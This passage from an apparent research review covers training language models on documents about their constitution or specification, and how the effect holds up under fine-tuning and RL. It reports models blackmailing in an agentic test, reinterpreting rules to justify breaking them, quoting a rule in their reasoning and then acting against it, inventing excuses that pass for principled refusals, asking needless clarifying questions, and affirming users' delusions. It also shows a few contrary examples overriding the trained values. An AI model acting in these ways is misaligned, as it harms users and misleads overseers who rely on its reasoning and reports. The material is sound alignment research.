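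In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's table, the document-trained model lost 29 points after further training on 2,500 ordinary examples, while the model trained on question–answer pairs gained slightly. After 5,000 examples, there was no significant difference between them. This suggests that documents are not more robust to later training than question–answer pairs, contrary to Brazilek and Tidmarsh's conclusion. The scores also measure compassion only roughly, because they rise when a model gets better at answering questions. A base Llama's score rose from 10% to between 17% and 20% after ordinary training with no special content about animals.

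However, the documents had some lasting effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared a model trained on the animal documents with one trained on similar documents about urban density. After both models had trained on 5,000 unrelated question–answer pairs, the first scored 55.7% and the second 44.8%. The animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, even though the documents never mentioned them. This experiment is better evidence that the content of the documents mattered, because the control model had also trained on documents.

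In another of their experiments, documents that presented compassion for animals as a trait of AI assistants raised scores more than documents about animal welfare that did not mention AI. Like Anthropic's results, this suggests that it helps to describe how AIs behave as well as what is good.

How much of the effect survives may depend on what the later training is about. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model trained on 3,000 animal documents, then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 programming examples. The score on the English questions fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after the helpfulness training, but was 65.2% after the programming training. The programming model also did better in other languages, although all of the fine-tuning was in English.

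These results could mean that training on helpfulness erases values and training on programming preserves them. But the helpfulness model also did much worse on English questions about moral reasoning in general, so it may simply have learned to give less thoughtful answers. Seawell and colleagues did not include a model without the animal documents, which would have helped to separate these explanations. They also found even lower scores after RL, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh had found that RL did not greatly reduce compassion.

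### Knowing the constitution and acting on it

A model could memorise its constitution and still ignore it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on different mixtures of constitution documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also did better on the open-ended questions and on the blackmail test. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had absorbed the content to some degree.

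The correlation is encouraging but does not show that knowing the constitution caused the better behaviour. The models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and reduced blackmail separately. Recall can also improve without behaviour improving. Kutasov and colleagues found that RL improved recall without improving scores on the open-ended questions, and could not explain why. In *Shallow Beliefs*, training on documents changed what a model said about reward hacking but did not have the intended effect on what it learned from later RL.

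Models also answered differently when the researchers asked "what does Claude think" instead of "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues infer that the models did not fully identify with Claude. The difference remained after fine-tuning on high-quality conversations in line with the constitution, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it. One possible cause is that the documents discuss Claude in the third person, so a model can learn their contents as facts about someone else.

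This is a problem for the self-knowledge account, in which a model learns about a character and applies the facts to itself. If the models only partly took themselves to be Claude, some of the reduction in blackmail probably came from a change in how they expected AIs in general to behave, which the stories were meant to produce. A developer could easily run the same check on Tern by asking the model both what Tern does before deleting a file and what "you" do before deleting one.

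### Whether the improvement survives reinforcement learning

Developers normally use RL after these stages, and it could undo their effects. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with four versions of a model from Anthropic's small Haiku class:

- One version had no constitution documents, only fine-tuning on general conversations and agent tasks, mostly harmless ones like mathematics and programming.
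- Another trained on the constitution documents and then had the same general fine-tuning.
- Another trained on the documents and then on high-quality conversations about harmlessness.
- The last trained on the documents and then on conversations in which users ask about the model's values and beliefs.

All four versions then went through RL on tasks that target harmlessness. Those that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding misbehaviour and in acting admirably. Kutasov and colleagues also report that the documents combine well with RL and produce a better final model.

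The first two versions provide the clearest evidence because they differ only in the documents. The other two cannot show whether documents add anything to high-quality conversations, because no version had those conversations without the documents. *Shallow Beliefs* notes that, in a different setting, Khursheed and colleagues found that adding documents to conversations based on a constitution did not improve alignment.

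Anthropic's RL also pushed the models in the same direction as the documents, whereas OpenAI left out safety training. OpenAI's documents were about various fictional AIs, and the company suggested that text about a model's own specification might work better. The two results are therefore compatible. Anthropic's result shows that the benefit of constitution documents can last through RL that rewards harmlessness, but not how well it would last through RL for other purposes.

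Kutasov and colleagues say their methods cannot replace good RL. They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training tasks encourage it. They also lack systematic evidence about larger models, and warn that other companies may get different results because of details in Anthropic's training that they have not documented.

The test scores of Anthropic's released models are weaker evidence about the effect of training on documents than they appear. Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in the test. But Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and it changed much else in its safety training for later models. The researchers also acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

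## Documents about a specification, read before alignment fine-tuning

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method. It appeared three days before Kutasov and colleagues published their results, and three of its five authors belonged to that group. The researchers first train a model on documents that discuss its specification, then fine-tune it on demonstrations, a stage they call alignment fine-tuning. They claim that the documents can determine what the model learns from the demonstrations, which is more specific than claiming that documents improve behaviour.

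This account of their work relies on later studies. Most of the figures come from Baines and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the main experiments, and some details come from Khursheed and colleagues, who adapted the method for their own models.

### Two explanations for a taste in cheese

Li and colleagues illustrated the idea with demonstrations that taught a model to prefer some cheeses to others. The model was supposed to like mild cheddar, American cheese, cream cheese, low-moisture mozzarella, Colby and Monterey Jack, and to dislike Appenzeller, Parmigiano-Reggiano, Roquefort, Brie de Meaux, Époisses and Stilton. Khursheed and colleagues later used the same two sets of cheeses.

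The first six cheeses are common in America and tend to be cheap. A model trained on these preferences could learn to favour American products, learn to favour affordable products, or learn only which cheeses to prefer, and the demonstrations fit all three equally well.

The documents gave a reason for the cheese preferences, which the demonstrations had left unexplained. One set attributed them to affordability and the other to love of America, while the fine-tuning stayed the same. If the method works, the first model should favour affordable things in general and the second should favour American things. Given a choice between a cheap imported car and an expensive American one, the first model should prefer the import and the second the American car, although the demonstrations concerned only cheese.

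Khursheed and colleagues wrote constitutions that show how much an explanation can add to a list. In one, the assistant likes its six cheeses because buying them supports American industry, and its opinion of a foreign cheese would rise if production moved to Wisconsin. Another assigns the two lists of cheeses without a reason and doesn't allow facts about a cheese to change them. A transcript in which the assistant recommends Colby over Stilton fits both constitutions. They would lead to different opinions only about a Stilton made in Wisconsin.

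Khursheed and colleagues adapted the document pipeline of Li and colleagues. They told Claude to make every paragraph about the assistant and to include the assistant's motives wherever the specification gives them, because a document can't explain a behaviour without giving the reason for it. They also banned dates, authors' names and citations, which might contradict real facts and make a document look fabricated. Writers could criticise the assistant, but a second model rejected any document in which the assistant breaks a rule, even if the writer calls this a failure. One document that passed reads like a customer support reply, assuring someone that ChatGPT's views on cheese are intended behaviour and not a bug.

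### Separating two effects of the documents

If a model trained on the America documents and then on cheese demonstrations becomes more pro-American, the documents alone might be the cause. Training on thousands of pages that praise American industry may well make a model favour American companies, regardless of the later training on cheese. Baines and colleagues call this spillover. It is not enough to support Li and colleagues' claim, which requires that the documents change the effect of the fine-tuning.

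Telling these apart takes four models. Let T(d, f) be a model's score for some trait, where d is 1 if the model trained on the documents and 0 if it did not, and f is 1 or 0 in the same way for the demonstrations. The quantity of interest is the interaction

$$I = T(1,1) - T(0,1) - T(1,0) + T(0,0)$$

If I is positive, the documents and demonstrations together raise the trait by more than the sum of their separate effects. Here is an example with invented figures, for the share of questions on which a model takes the pro-American side:

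| | No cheese demonstrations | Cheese demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 30% | 35% |
| America documents | 50% | 70% |

The documents alone add 20 percentage points and the demonstrations alone add 5. If the effects were additive, the model with both would reach 55%. It reaches 70%, so the interaction is 15 points.

If that model had reached only 55%, the interaction would have been zero. An experimenter who compared only the two models in the right-hand column would still have seen a rise from 35% to 55%, and might have wrongly concluded that the documents changed how the cheese training generalised.

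The formula can also miss a real interaction. If the documents alone had raised the share to 95%, the demonstrations could have added at most another 5 points, and the formula would give I = 0 even if the final model took the pro-American side every time.

### The cheese experiment in six models

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Qwen, Mistral Nemo and Granite families. They made six versions of each model by training it on the affordability documents, the America documents or neither, and then fine-tuning it with or without examples that favour cream cheese. The reproduction is approximate because some of the original data and scoring code was not public.

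The table shows the interaction for each model, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
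| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

Six of the twelve effects are clearly positive, Gemma's America effect is marginal, and the other five are indistinguishable from zero. Six is far more than chance in the choice of test questions would produce, since fewer than one interval in twelve should lie entirely above zero if the documents never changed the effect of the fine-tuning. However, each interval comes from a single training run, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs of the same model.

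The average of the twelve effects is about 0.06, and they follow no obvious pattern. Nemo has the largest effect for affordability and none for America, and the reverse is true of Llama. Only Granite has a clear effect for both. If some models were simply better at applying explanations to new cases, they should have done so with both. Results also varied between models when O'Brien and colleagues used documents to limit what a model generalised from bad examples.

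The evidence for spillover was stronger. After training on the America documents, OLMo, Qwen and Nemo were more pro-American without the cheese examples than with them. In Qwen, the affordability documents helped equally whether or not the cheese examples followed. In Llama and OLMo, adding the affordability documents to the cheese examples did not improve on the cheese examples alone.

In OLMo's America result, the interaction is clearly positive even though the cheese examples made the version with documents less pro-American. The examples must therefore have lowered the score of the version without documents even more, by over 0.092. The documents apparently limited an unwanted side effect of the fine-tuning. The interaction is real, but it doesn't show that the model learned to be pro-American from the cheese examples.

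Baines and colleagues conclude that the effects are small and inconsistent at this scale, which seems fair. Spillover could still be useful to a developer if documents about Tern make it more careful before it trains on any transcripts. But the method's main appeal was that documents could determine what a model learns from ambiguous transcripts, and spillover gives no reason to expect that they will.

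### Rules with and without reasons

Li and colleagues also compared a specification that only listed rules with one that explained the values behind the same rules. Khursheed and colleagues report that the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it. For example, Tern might decide that old log files belong to the system and so don't count as the user's files. That argument is harder to make if the specification explains that people often cannot recover what an agent deletes.

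Khursheed and colleagues found much less difference in their comparison. They trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons for the rules. In another, the rules bind the model because its constitution assigns them. The third based every rule on loyalty to America; for example, honesty matters because it helps Americans outcompete foreign rivals.

The models learned the explanations. By the end of training, they almost always chose the listed cheese over its rival and the American company over a foreign one, which the original model rarely did. When the researchers asked for reasons, one model cited its constitution and another cited American interests, as the documents had taught them. But the explanations did little to improve their behaviour elsewhere. In the agentic misalignment test, the models without an underlying value took harmful actions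 somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b, and the patriotic model took them about as often as the original.

These results do not directly contradict those of Li and colleagues. The later fine-tuning demonstrated all five rules, including the one about favouring America, so the explanations had little to add. Loyalty to a country also has little obvious connection to not blackmailing a colleague. Each constitution had only one training run, so small differences between them are hard to interpret.

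### Results on the agentic misalignment test

The method's strongest results come from two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. For these models, Li and colleagues used a specification about alignment and 9,963 demonstrations in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. Baines and colleagues reran the agentic misalignment test on the trained models that Li and colleagues released. The table gives the rate of harmful actions.

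| | Qwen3, reported | Qwen3, re-measured | Qwen2.5, reported | Qwen2.5, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54% | 51% | 68% | 67% |
| Demonstrations only | 14% | 14% | 48% | 48% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 7% | 11% | 5% | 3% |

Qwen2.5 misbehaved in nearly half of its runs when trained on the demonstrations alone, and adding the documents almost eliminated the problem. Baines and colleagues, who were more sceptical, repeated the fine-tuning and found that the model misbehaved in 6% of runs with the documents and 44% without.

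With Qwen3, by contrast, nearly all of the improvement came from the demonstrations. The documents added 7 percentage points when first measured, but only about 3 when re-measured. A developer who had tried the method only on Qwen3 might reasonably have decided that the documents were not worth the effort.

Neither model's results show whether the documents changed what it learned from the demonstrations. The formula also requires results from a fourth model, trained on the documents but not the demonstrations. If the documents reduce blackmail by themselves, as the constitution documents did for Claude, some or all of the improvement in Qwen2.5 could be spillover.

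### When a few demonstrations contradict the specification

Real training data contains mistakes. Some of Tern's transcripts might come from an older agent that deleted files without asking, and a reviewer could easily miss them. Li and colleagues reported that their method was robust to examples that oppose the specification. Baines and colleagues tested this and found the method much less robust than reported.

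Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a reversed answer to each question in the demonstrations, and the 9,199 that passed a vote by a judge model were kept. Reversed answers then replaced a fixed share of the good ones. The questions, the number of examples and the training procedure stayed the same.

For Qwen2.5 trained on documents about the specification, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of the fine-tuning demonstrations, fewer than 200, opposed the specification. When 20% opposed it, the rate reached 67%, the same as for a model with no alignment training.

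The documents kept some of their value at the lower dose. Without them, the 2% of opposing examples brought Qwen2.5 to 65%, so the documents still more than halved the rate. Baines and colleagues describe this as the documents reducing the effect of the conflicting examples. In percentage points, though, the harm was about the same either way, a rise of 25 points with the documents and 21 without. The model with documents ended up lower because it had started lower. (The model without documents was already near its ceiling, so this comparison may be a little unfair to the documents.)

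Qwen3 was less sensitive to opposing examples. Its misbehaviour rose gradually and returned to the 51% baseline only when these examples made up 80% of the data.

Part of the disagreement with the original paper seems to come from an inconsistency within it. In its chart of opposing examples, Qwen2.5's misbehavior rate before any such examples is roughly 50% with documents and 70% without. Elsewhere the paper reports 5% and 48% for the same two conditions, and the released models match these lower figures. A model that already misbehaves half the time has little room to get worse before it reaches the baseline, so its curve will look flat even if the training is fragile.

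For their reproduction, Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct the original training code, opposing examples and general conversation data, which were not public. Their reversed answers might be more persuasive than the originals. Still, they found a similar sensitivity to small amounts of contrary data in a trading game they designed, so the result is less likely to depend on one reconstructed dataset.

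### Google DeepMind's failures with Gemini

In June 2026, Google DeepMind described its attempt to apply the method of Li and colleagues to Gemini 3 Flash. The benefits of the documents often added to those of the demonstrations. Spillover would also produce additive effects, so this success is not evidence of an interaction. The failures during the attempt are more informative because several could be mistaken for successes.

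The researchers measured recall of the traits by asking open questions such as "What are three important values?" They scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 by how closely it matched a trait on their list. They kept the questions abstract so that the score would measure only what the model knew. The early versions improved on this test before their behaviour improved. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less.

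Both findings can be right, because Anthropic compared document mixtures that mostly worked to some degree, while Gemini's first documents did not work at all. Recall is probably necessary for this kind of training to work, but a developer who tests only recall could stop too early.

Tests of behaviour should include users who push back, because otherwise they won't reveal a model that abandons its position whenever the user disagrees. Google DeepMind points out that some failures cannot appear in a single exchange. Tern might refuse to delete a folder at the first request but give in at the third, even though the user never answered its question about which files matter.

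#### Lost skills that look like good behaviour

The synthetic conversations, as well as the documents, damaged the model's general abilities. Because the conversations contained no tool calls, the model sometimes became worse at using tools, and it might then invent a reason for not using one.

This is a serious problem for safety tests. One of the tests gives an agent a target and a way to meet it by breaking a constraint. An agent that has lost the ability to use its tools cannot break the constraint, and if it also makes up an excuse, its failure looks like a principled refusal. Similarly, a version of Tern that could no longer call the delete command would never break the file rule. To detect this, developers have to check that Tern still deletes files when the user has approved it.

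The researchers had more success mixing the synthetic conversations into their usual fine-tuning data. Training on the synthetic conversations alone after ordinary fine-tuning was much more likely to make the model behave strangely. They also tried a form of preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It occasionally worked slightly better than supervised fine-tuning, but it was harder to keep stable, and they don't recommend it.

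#### Learning the behaviour without the condition

Gemini's habit of asking for clarification when nobody needed it is a case of "if X, then Y" learned as "always Y". The loss function shows how weak the pressure to learn the condition can be. Suppose that each example contains one point at which the assistant either shows the trait or does not, and that the situation calls for the trait in all but a share q of the examples. A model that has learned the condition can predict this point perfectly. The best that a model without the condition can do is to expect the trait with probability 1 − q every time, and its average extra loss is

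$$H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

If one example in a hundred is an exception, the extra loss is 0.056 nats per example. If half are exceptions, it is 0.69, about twelve times as much. If there are no exceptions, the extra loss is zero, and training does not push the model to learn when Tern should simply do the task.

#### Patterns that nobody intended

Reading individual examples does not reveal this kind of problem, because each one can be reasonable. Google DeepMind therefore built a tool that searches the dataset as a whole. A language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring features. The tool merges the lists, discards any feature that appeared in only one batch, and counts how often the rest occur in a larger sample.

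The researchers used it to investigate why Gemini was doing worse on a test in which the model plays therapist to a client with delusions. Many of the training conversations opened by validating the user's feelings, and the researchers suspected that this led the model to accept the user's beliefs too. When they removed those conversations and trained again, the share of replies that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, but the model confirmed delusions about as often as before. In another version, removing conversations that opened by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user reduced such openings from 52% to 41%, again with little change in the delusion score.

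The suspected cause was therefore probably wrong, but the experiment showed that a model can pick up habits from synthetic conversations that don't show up in a safety score. Documents have an advantage here because they can convey how an assistant behaves without also teaching the model how to open a reply. But documents also have recurring patterns, and Google DeepMind added rules against the most common ones, including text that reads like corporate praise for Gemini. For developers who cannot afford to use the best model at every step, it recommends saving that model for criticising and rewriting drafts. If the model was free to rewrite a draft completely, it could produce a better document from even a poor first draft than it could in a single attempt.

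## A trading charter and an invented programming language

Cheese is an awkward subject for this kind of experiment because every language model has already read a great deal about America and prices. So for their main tests, Baines and colleagues invented two subjects that no model could have read about. One is a shipping trade in which AI clerks assign crews to voyages. The other is Python 4, a supposed successor to the programming language Python 3, with some very strange rules. Inventing the subjects let the researchers decide which rules would appear only in the documents and which would also appear in the later examples.

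### Two ways to choose a crew

In the shipping experiment, called Dispatch, an AI clerk receives a docket that lists one or more trading runs and the crews bidding for them, and picks a crew for each run. Baines and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about how such clerks decide. In one set, clerks apply a rulebook called the Qalvori charter. In the other, they make as much money as possible for the company, which means choosing the lowest quote because the payment for each run is fixed.

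The charter assigns runs to crews and never mentions money. A crew qualifies for a run if its skill rating is at least as high as the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew with the longest time since its last run, then the most deferrals that quarter, then the lower registry rank.

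In a docket with invented figures, a run needs three sailors for five days, has a difficulty of 4, requires experience in tide timing and pays 700 coins. All three crews have that specialty.

| Crew | Skill | Runs this week | Runs this year | Mobilisation fee | Daily rate per sailor | Specialty supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 | 0 | 4 | 40 | 15 | 35 |
| Brock | 5 | 1 | 9 | 60 | 18 | 50 |
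| Corvo | 4 | 2 | 6 | 100 | 24 | 60 |

Three sailors working for five days earn 15 daily wages. Alder's quote is therefore 40 + 15 × 15 + 35 = 300 coins, Brock's is 380 and Corvo's is 520. A clerk that follows the profit rule chooses Alder, which leaves the company 400 coins. A clerk that follows the charter must reject Alder, whose skill is too low. It then prefers Corvo to Brock because Corvo has had fewer runs this year, although this leaves the company only 180 coins.

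If Corvo had quoted 250 coins, both clerks would have chosen it, and the answer would not have shown which rule the clerk was following. Because the charter ignores cost, Baines and colleagues could change the quotes to generate as many dockets as they wanted where the clerks would agree, or where they would differ.

### How the models trained

The researchers used Google's Gemma 3 in three sizes (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion. They started from base models and put each through three stages:

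1. Midtraining on the documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma saw up to 50 million tokens of documents, counting four passes over the same text, and the two larger models saw up to 190 million. One version of GLM saw a billion tokens about the charter.
2. General training in following instructions, on about 100 million tokens of conversations.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on 8,192 example dockets. The answer to each was a single line that named the crew and gave no reason.

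Control models had only ordinary text in the first stage, with the same total number of tokens.

Baines and colleagues took unusual care to make the two sets of documents alike. Each document's format, such as an incident report or a logbook, came from a fixed list, and a language model that was given neither rule planned its title, audience and summary. Another model then wrote the document twice, once for each rule. The documents never denied the opposite rule, which avoided models' trouble with negation. Half worked through a particular case, and half described the practice in general terms. All of them had to show the clerk's ultimate aim as well as the procedure.

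### Examples that fit both rules

In the first test, the two rules led to the same crew in all 8,192 examples. The researchers then gave the models dockets on which the rules led to different crews. The table shows the results for GLM after 190 million tokens of documents. Each cell gives the share of choices that followed the charter, then the share that followed the profit rule. The remaining choices were other crews or were unreadable.

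| Documents | Before fine-tuning | Ambiguous examples only | 2% of examples favour profit | 2% of examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% / 7% | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Charter | 33% / 14% | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Profit | 19% / 30% | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

After fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, GLM followed the charter 90% of the time if it had earlier been trained on documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if those documents were about profit. The fine-tuning examples were identical in both cases, so the documents must have caused the difference.

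This is much stronger evidence than the cheese experiment that documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations. The same formula for the interaction gives 90 − 37 − 33 + 16 = 36 percentage points for the charter, compared with an average of about 6 for cheese. The interaction for profit is 14 points, but the model had less room to improve. If unreadable answers are left out, the interaction for the charter rises to about 45 points, which suggests that it didn't arise mainly because the examples taught the models to answer in the right format. More than half of the control model's answers were unreadable before fine-tuning.

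Training on the charter documents also made two of the three smaller models follow the charter more often. With the largest amounts of charter text, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma followed the charter in 75% of choices, against 43% for its control, and the 12-billion-parameter version did so in 65%, against 22%. The smallest Gemma chose the cheapest crew at least 80% of the time whichever documents it was trained on. More charter text helped up to a point, but GLM did no better with a billion tokens (89%) than with 190 million.

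These percentages depend partly on how the researchers set the prices. They adjusted the gaps between quotes until a control model chose each rule about equally often, so that neither rule started with a large advantage. If the savings had been bigger, models might well have followed the charter less often.

### What 164 opposing examples did

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with dockets on which the rules led to different answers and the answer given followed the rule that the documents had not taught. This reduced the charter-trained GLM's charter choices from 90% to 13% and the profit-trained GLM's profit choices from 92% to 46%.

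The charter documents had almost no remaining effect, since the control model trained on the same 164 examples still followed the charter 5% of the time. The profit documents kept more of their effect. When 2% of the examples favoured the charter, the profit-trained model chose profit in 46% of cases, compared with 9% for the control. This was the only clear case of resistance the researchers found. It did not appear in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, which chose profit 17% of the time with the profit documents and 11% without them. GLM, the model that did show it, was also somewhat erratic, and 38% of its answers were unreadable when the 164 examples agreed with its documents.

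It is debatable whether the documents failed here. The profit rule fits all 8,192 examples in the altered set, while the charter fits only 8,028. A new employee who had read the manual and then watched the same decisions might also conclude that the company wanted the cheapest crew. On this view, the model learned from the only examples that indicated which rule to follow.

However, another test counts against this defence. Baines and colleagues trained GLM on a mixture in which 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. Both rules fit this mixture equally well, so the documents could have determined which one the model followed, but most of their benefit disappeared here too. Documents seem to have a strong influence when all the examples are ambiguous, but a weak one as soon as any of the examples favour one rule.

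This is a serious limitation for developers. Some of Tern's training transcripts will probably come from tasks where the agent deleted files and nobody objected, and 164 bad transcripts among 8,192 would be easy to miss. Qwen2.5 was similarly sensitive in the reproduction of model spec midtraining.

### Right answers about the charter, wrong crews

The model trained on the 164 opposing examples still answered questions about the charter roughly as well as the model trained on only ambiguous examples. Baines and colleagues gave both models a multiple-choice quiz on the seven clauses that can decide a choice of crew, and asked them to explain how they would choose a crew.

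The two models also behaved alike outside the shipping trade. In one question, a fairness policy entitled one supplier to the next order, but another supplier was cheaper. The models were about equally likely to follow the policy. Charter rules also appeared about equally often in their advice on unrelated matters, such as how to choose between two equally qualified nurses. But when they had to assign crews, one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%.

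The opposing examples were all dockets with one-line answers, which may be why they changed how the model filled in dockets but not how it answered in conversation. This makes the problem hard to notice. A developer who tested Tern by asking about its file rule, or even by posing dilemmas about other people's files, could get excellent answers from an agent that deletes files at work. *Shallow Beliefs*, which used a different model and subject, also found that what a model says after training on documents poorly predicts what it will learn from later training.

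Reminding a model of the charter did not help much either. Baines and colleagues tried adding various instructions to the prompts of Gemma models that had trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents. Only including the full rules made a significant difference. Telling a model to act as an AI dispatcher did not, and neither did naming the charter and telling the model to follow it. The name should have been enough if the models could readily recall the rules and apply them on request.

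The researchers also tried adding a short phrase to each example answer, such as a sign-off stating that the clerk had followed the charter's order of precedence. This had no strong effect in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Kutasov and colleagues got far better results from demonstrations with ethical reasoning, but their demonstrations explained how the model had reached its decision, which a formulaic sign-off barely does.

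### Clauses that no example used

To test held-out rules, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning, the limit of three runs a week and the comparison of deferrals. The documents covered all seven clauses, but the answer to an example docket never depended on either of these two.

In the docket above, if Corvo had already completed three runs this week, it would no longer qualify, and Brock would be the correct choice under the charter. The test required a model to apply this weekly limit after learning it only from documents. In every example the model had practised on, some other clause had determined the choice.

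Training on up to 190 million tokens of documents raised the share of correct charter choices on held-out clauses from 19% to 53% in one case and from 26% to 37% in the other, which still left the models unreliable. Similar clauses were easy to learn from demonstrations. When all 8,192 examples favoured the charter over profit, even control models that had read nothing about the charter followed the practised clauses in 95% to 98% of choices.

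#### How much the worked cases contributed

Even these modest gains relied partly on demonstrations inside the documents. One memo in the corpus, which differs from a demonstration only in format, works through a case in which four crews have each had 14 runs this year and have waited 18 days since the last one. It lists their deferrals and gives the run to Pearltide, which has the most.

When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two held-out clauses with the same amount of general description, the models followed those clauses even less. On the practised clauses, GLM's score barely changed, from 90% to 89%, while the larger Gemma's fell from 75% to 64%.

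Baines and colleagues removed the worked cases for every clause from the documents used to train the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The full documents had raised the model's charter choices from 22% to 65% after ambiguous fine-tuning. Documents with only general description raised them to 37%, so description alone produced about a third of the increase. Neither version had much effect on the held-out clauses in this model.

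Describing the rules might have had even less effect without any examples. The instructions for the general documents allowed short illustrations, and one of the published samples includes a small worked case, explaining that a clerk must prefer a crew with three deferrals to a crew with one.

Removing the worked cases from the profit documents made little difference. Without them, 79% of choices followed profit, compared with 81% when they were included and 69% in the control. This is probably because "choose the lowest total quote" is a single instruction that a model can already carry out, while the charter is a procedure with several steps in a fixed order. If so, plain description should work better for Tern's rule about asking before it deletes a file than for a complicated policy on which files need whose approval. Documents about a policy like that should follow particular requests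 through to the right decision.

### Practising with rewards

Baines and colleagues also tried RL in place of supervised fine-tuning, with a reward for choosing the right crew. They again used dockets on which both rules gave the same answer, so following either rule earned the same reward.

For this, the researchers used a newer Gemma model with 26 billion parameters and a shortcut called grafting. They trained the base model on the documents, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. They then had one version practise without written reasoning and another with it.

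The effect of the documents nearly disappeared when models answered without reasoning. Models that did reason would quote the charter and then choose the more profitable crew anyway. The second result is more worrying because someone who skimmed the reasoning would see the right rule and could easily assume the model had applied it.

RL may not be the only cause, because the documents had a weak effect on this model even before RL. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous dockets, the grafted model followed the charter in 40% of choices, compared with 20% for its control and 90% for GLM. Before any fine-tuning, the grafted model chose profit slightly more often than the charter (32% against 26%), whereas the charter-trained GLM preferred the charter. Following either rule earned the same reward, so RL may have strengthened the model's existing preference.

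Even so, the result suggests that a reward can weaken a specification's influence without opposing the specification. This is consistent with OpenAI finding weak results after RL on unrelated tasks, while Kutasov and colleagues found lasting improvements after RL for harmlessness.

### Python 4

The second invented subject is a programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons. The documents included forum questions, tutorials and internal e-mails. They made many absurd claims about the language and its history, including that Python 4 runs only on machines with a graphics processor or similar chip, and that the creator of Python has publicly apologised for a feature of Python 3.

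Baines and colleagues trained GLM and two Gemma 4 models, with 12 and 31 billion parameters, on up to 200 million tokens of these documents. They then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 1,024 examples. Nine in ten were correct Python 4 programs, and the rest were ordinary conversations. The programs demonstrated four of the language's rules and never used another four.

The table gives the share of test questions on which GLM used each rule. The "documents" columns are for the version that was trained on 200 million tokens.

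| Rule | No documents, 1,024 examples | Documents, no examples | Documents, 256 examples | Documents, 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrated in the examples** | | | | |
| End each line with two semicolons | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Write results into an argument instead of returning them | 100% | 75% | 100% | 98% |
| State how much memory a variable needs | 9% | 31% | 62% | 66% |
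| Count list positions from 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Held out of the examples** | | | | |
| Multiply nested lists with @ | 0% | 84% | 66% | 42% |
| Use a negative position to leave an item out | 0% | 93% | 94% | 72% |
| Write AND, OR and NOT in capitals | 0% | 65% | 63% | 22% |
| Put underscores in large numbers | 0% | 57% | 48% | 63% |
| **All four held-out rules** | 0% | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |

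GLM used the four held-out rules in 74.6% of cases before it had practised on any examples. Its use of negative positions is particularly impressive because the rule contradicts what the model learned from an enormous amount of real code. In real Python, `xs[-2]` means the second item from the end, but in Python 4 it means the whole list without its second item.

The Python 4 documents are full of code, so they demonstrated the rules as well as describing them. In one of them, a scientist's notebook, the writer works out why a simulation has gone wrong and shows both the faulty line and the correction. This result therefore does not prove that description alone is enough. The task was also closer to the training text than the Dispatch task was, since writing a program resembles continuing a tutorial more than filling in a docket does.

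#### How practice weakened the other rules

Fine-tuning on the demonstrated rules made GLM use the held-out ones less. After 1,024 examples, its rate of use had fallen to 49.6%, and of the four rules, only underscores in large numbers did not decline in use. The rate fell from 60% to 24% for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma and from 48% to 9% for the 12-billion-parameter one. This surprised Baines and colleagues, because nothing in the examples contradicted the held-out rules.

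The models may have forgotten some of what they had read, as often happens when training moves on to something else. Or they may have treated the examples as a complete picture of the language. A programmer who had studied hundreds of Python 4 programs that never use @ might reasonably suspect that nobody uses it.

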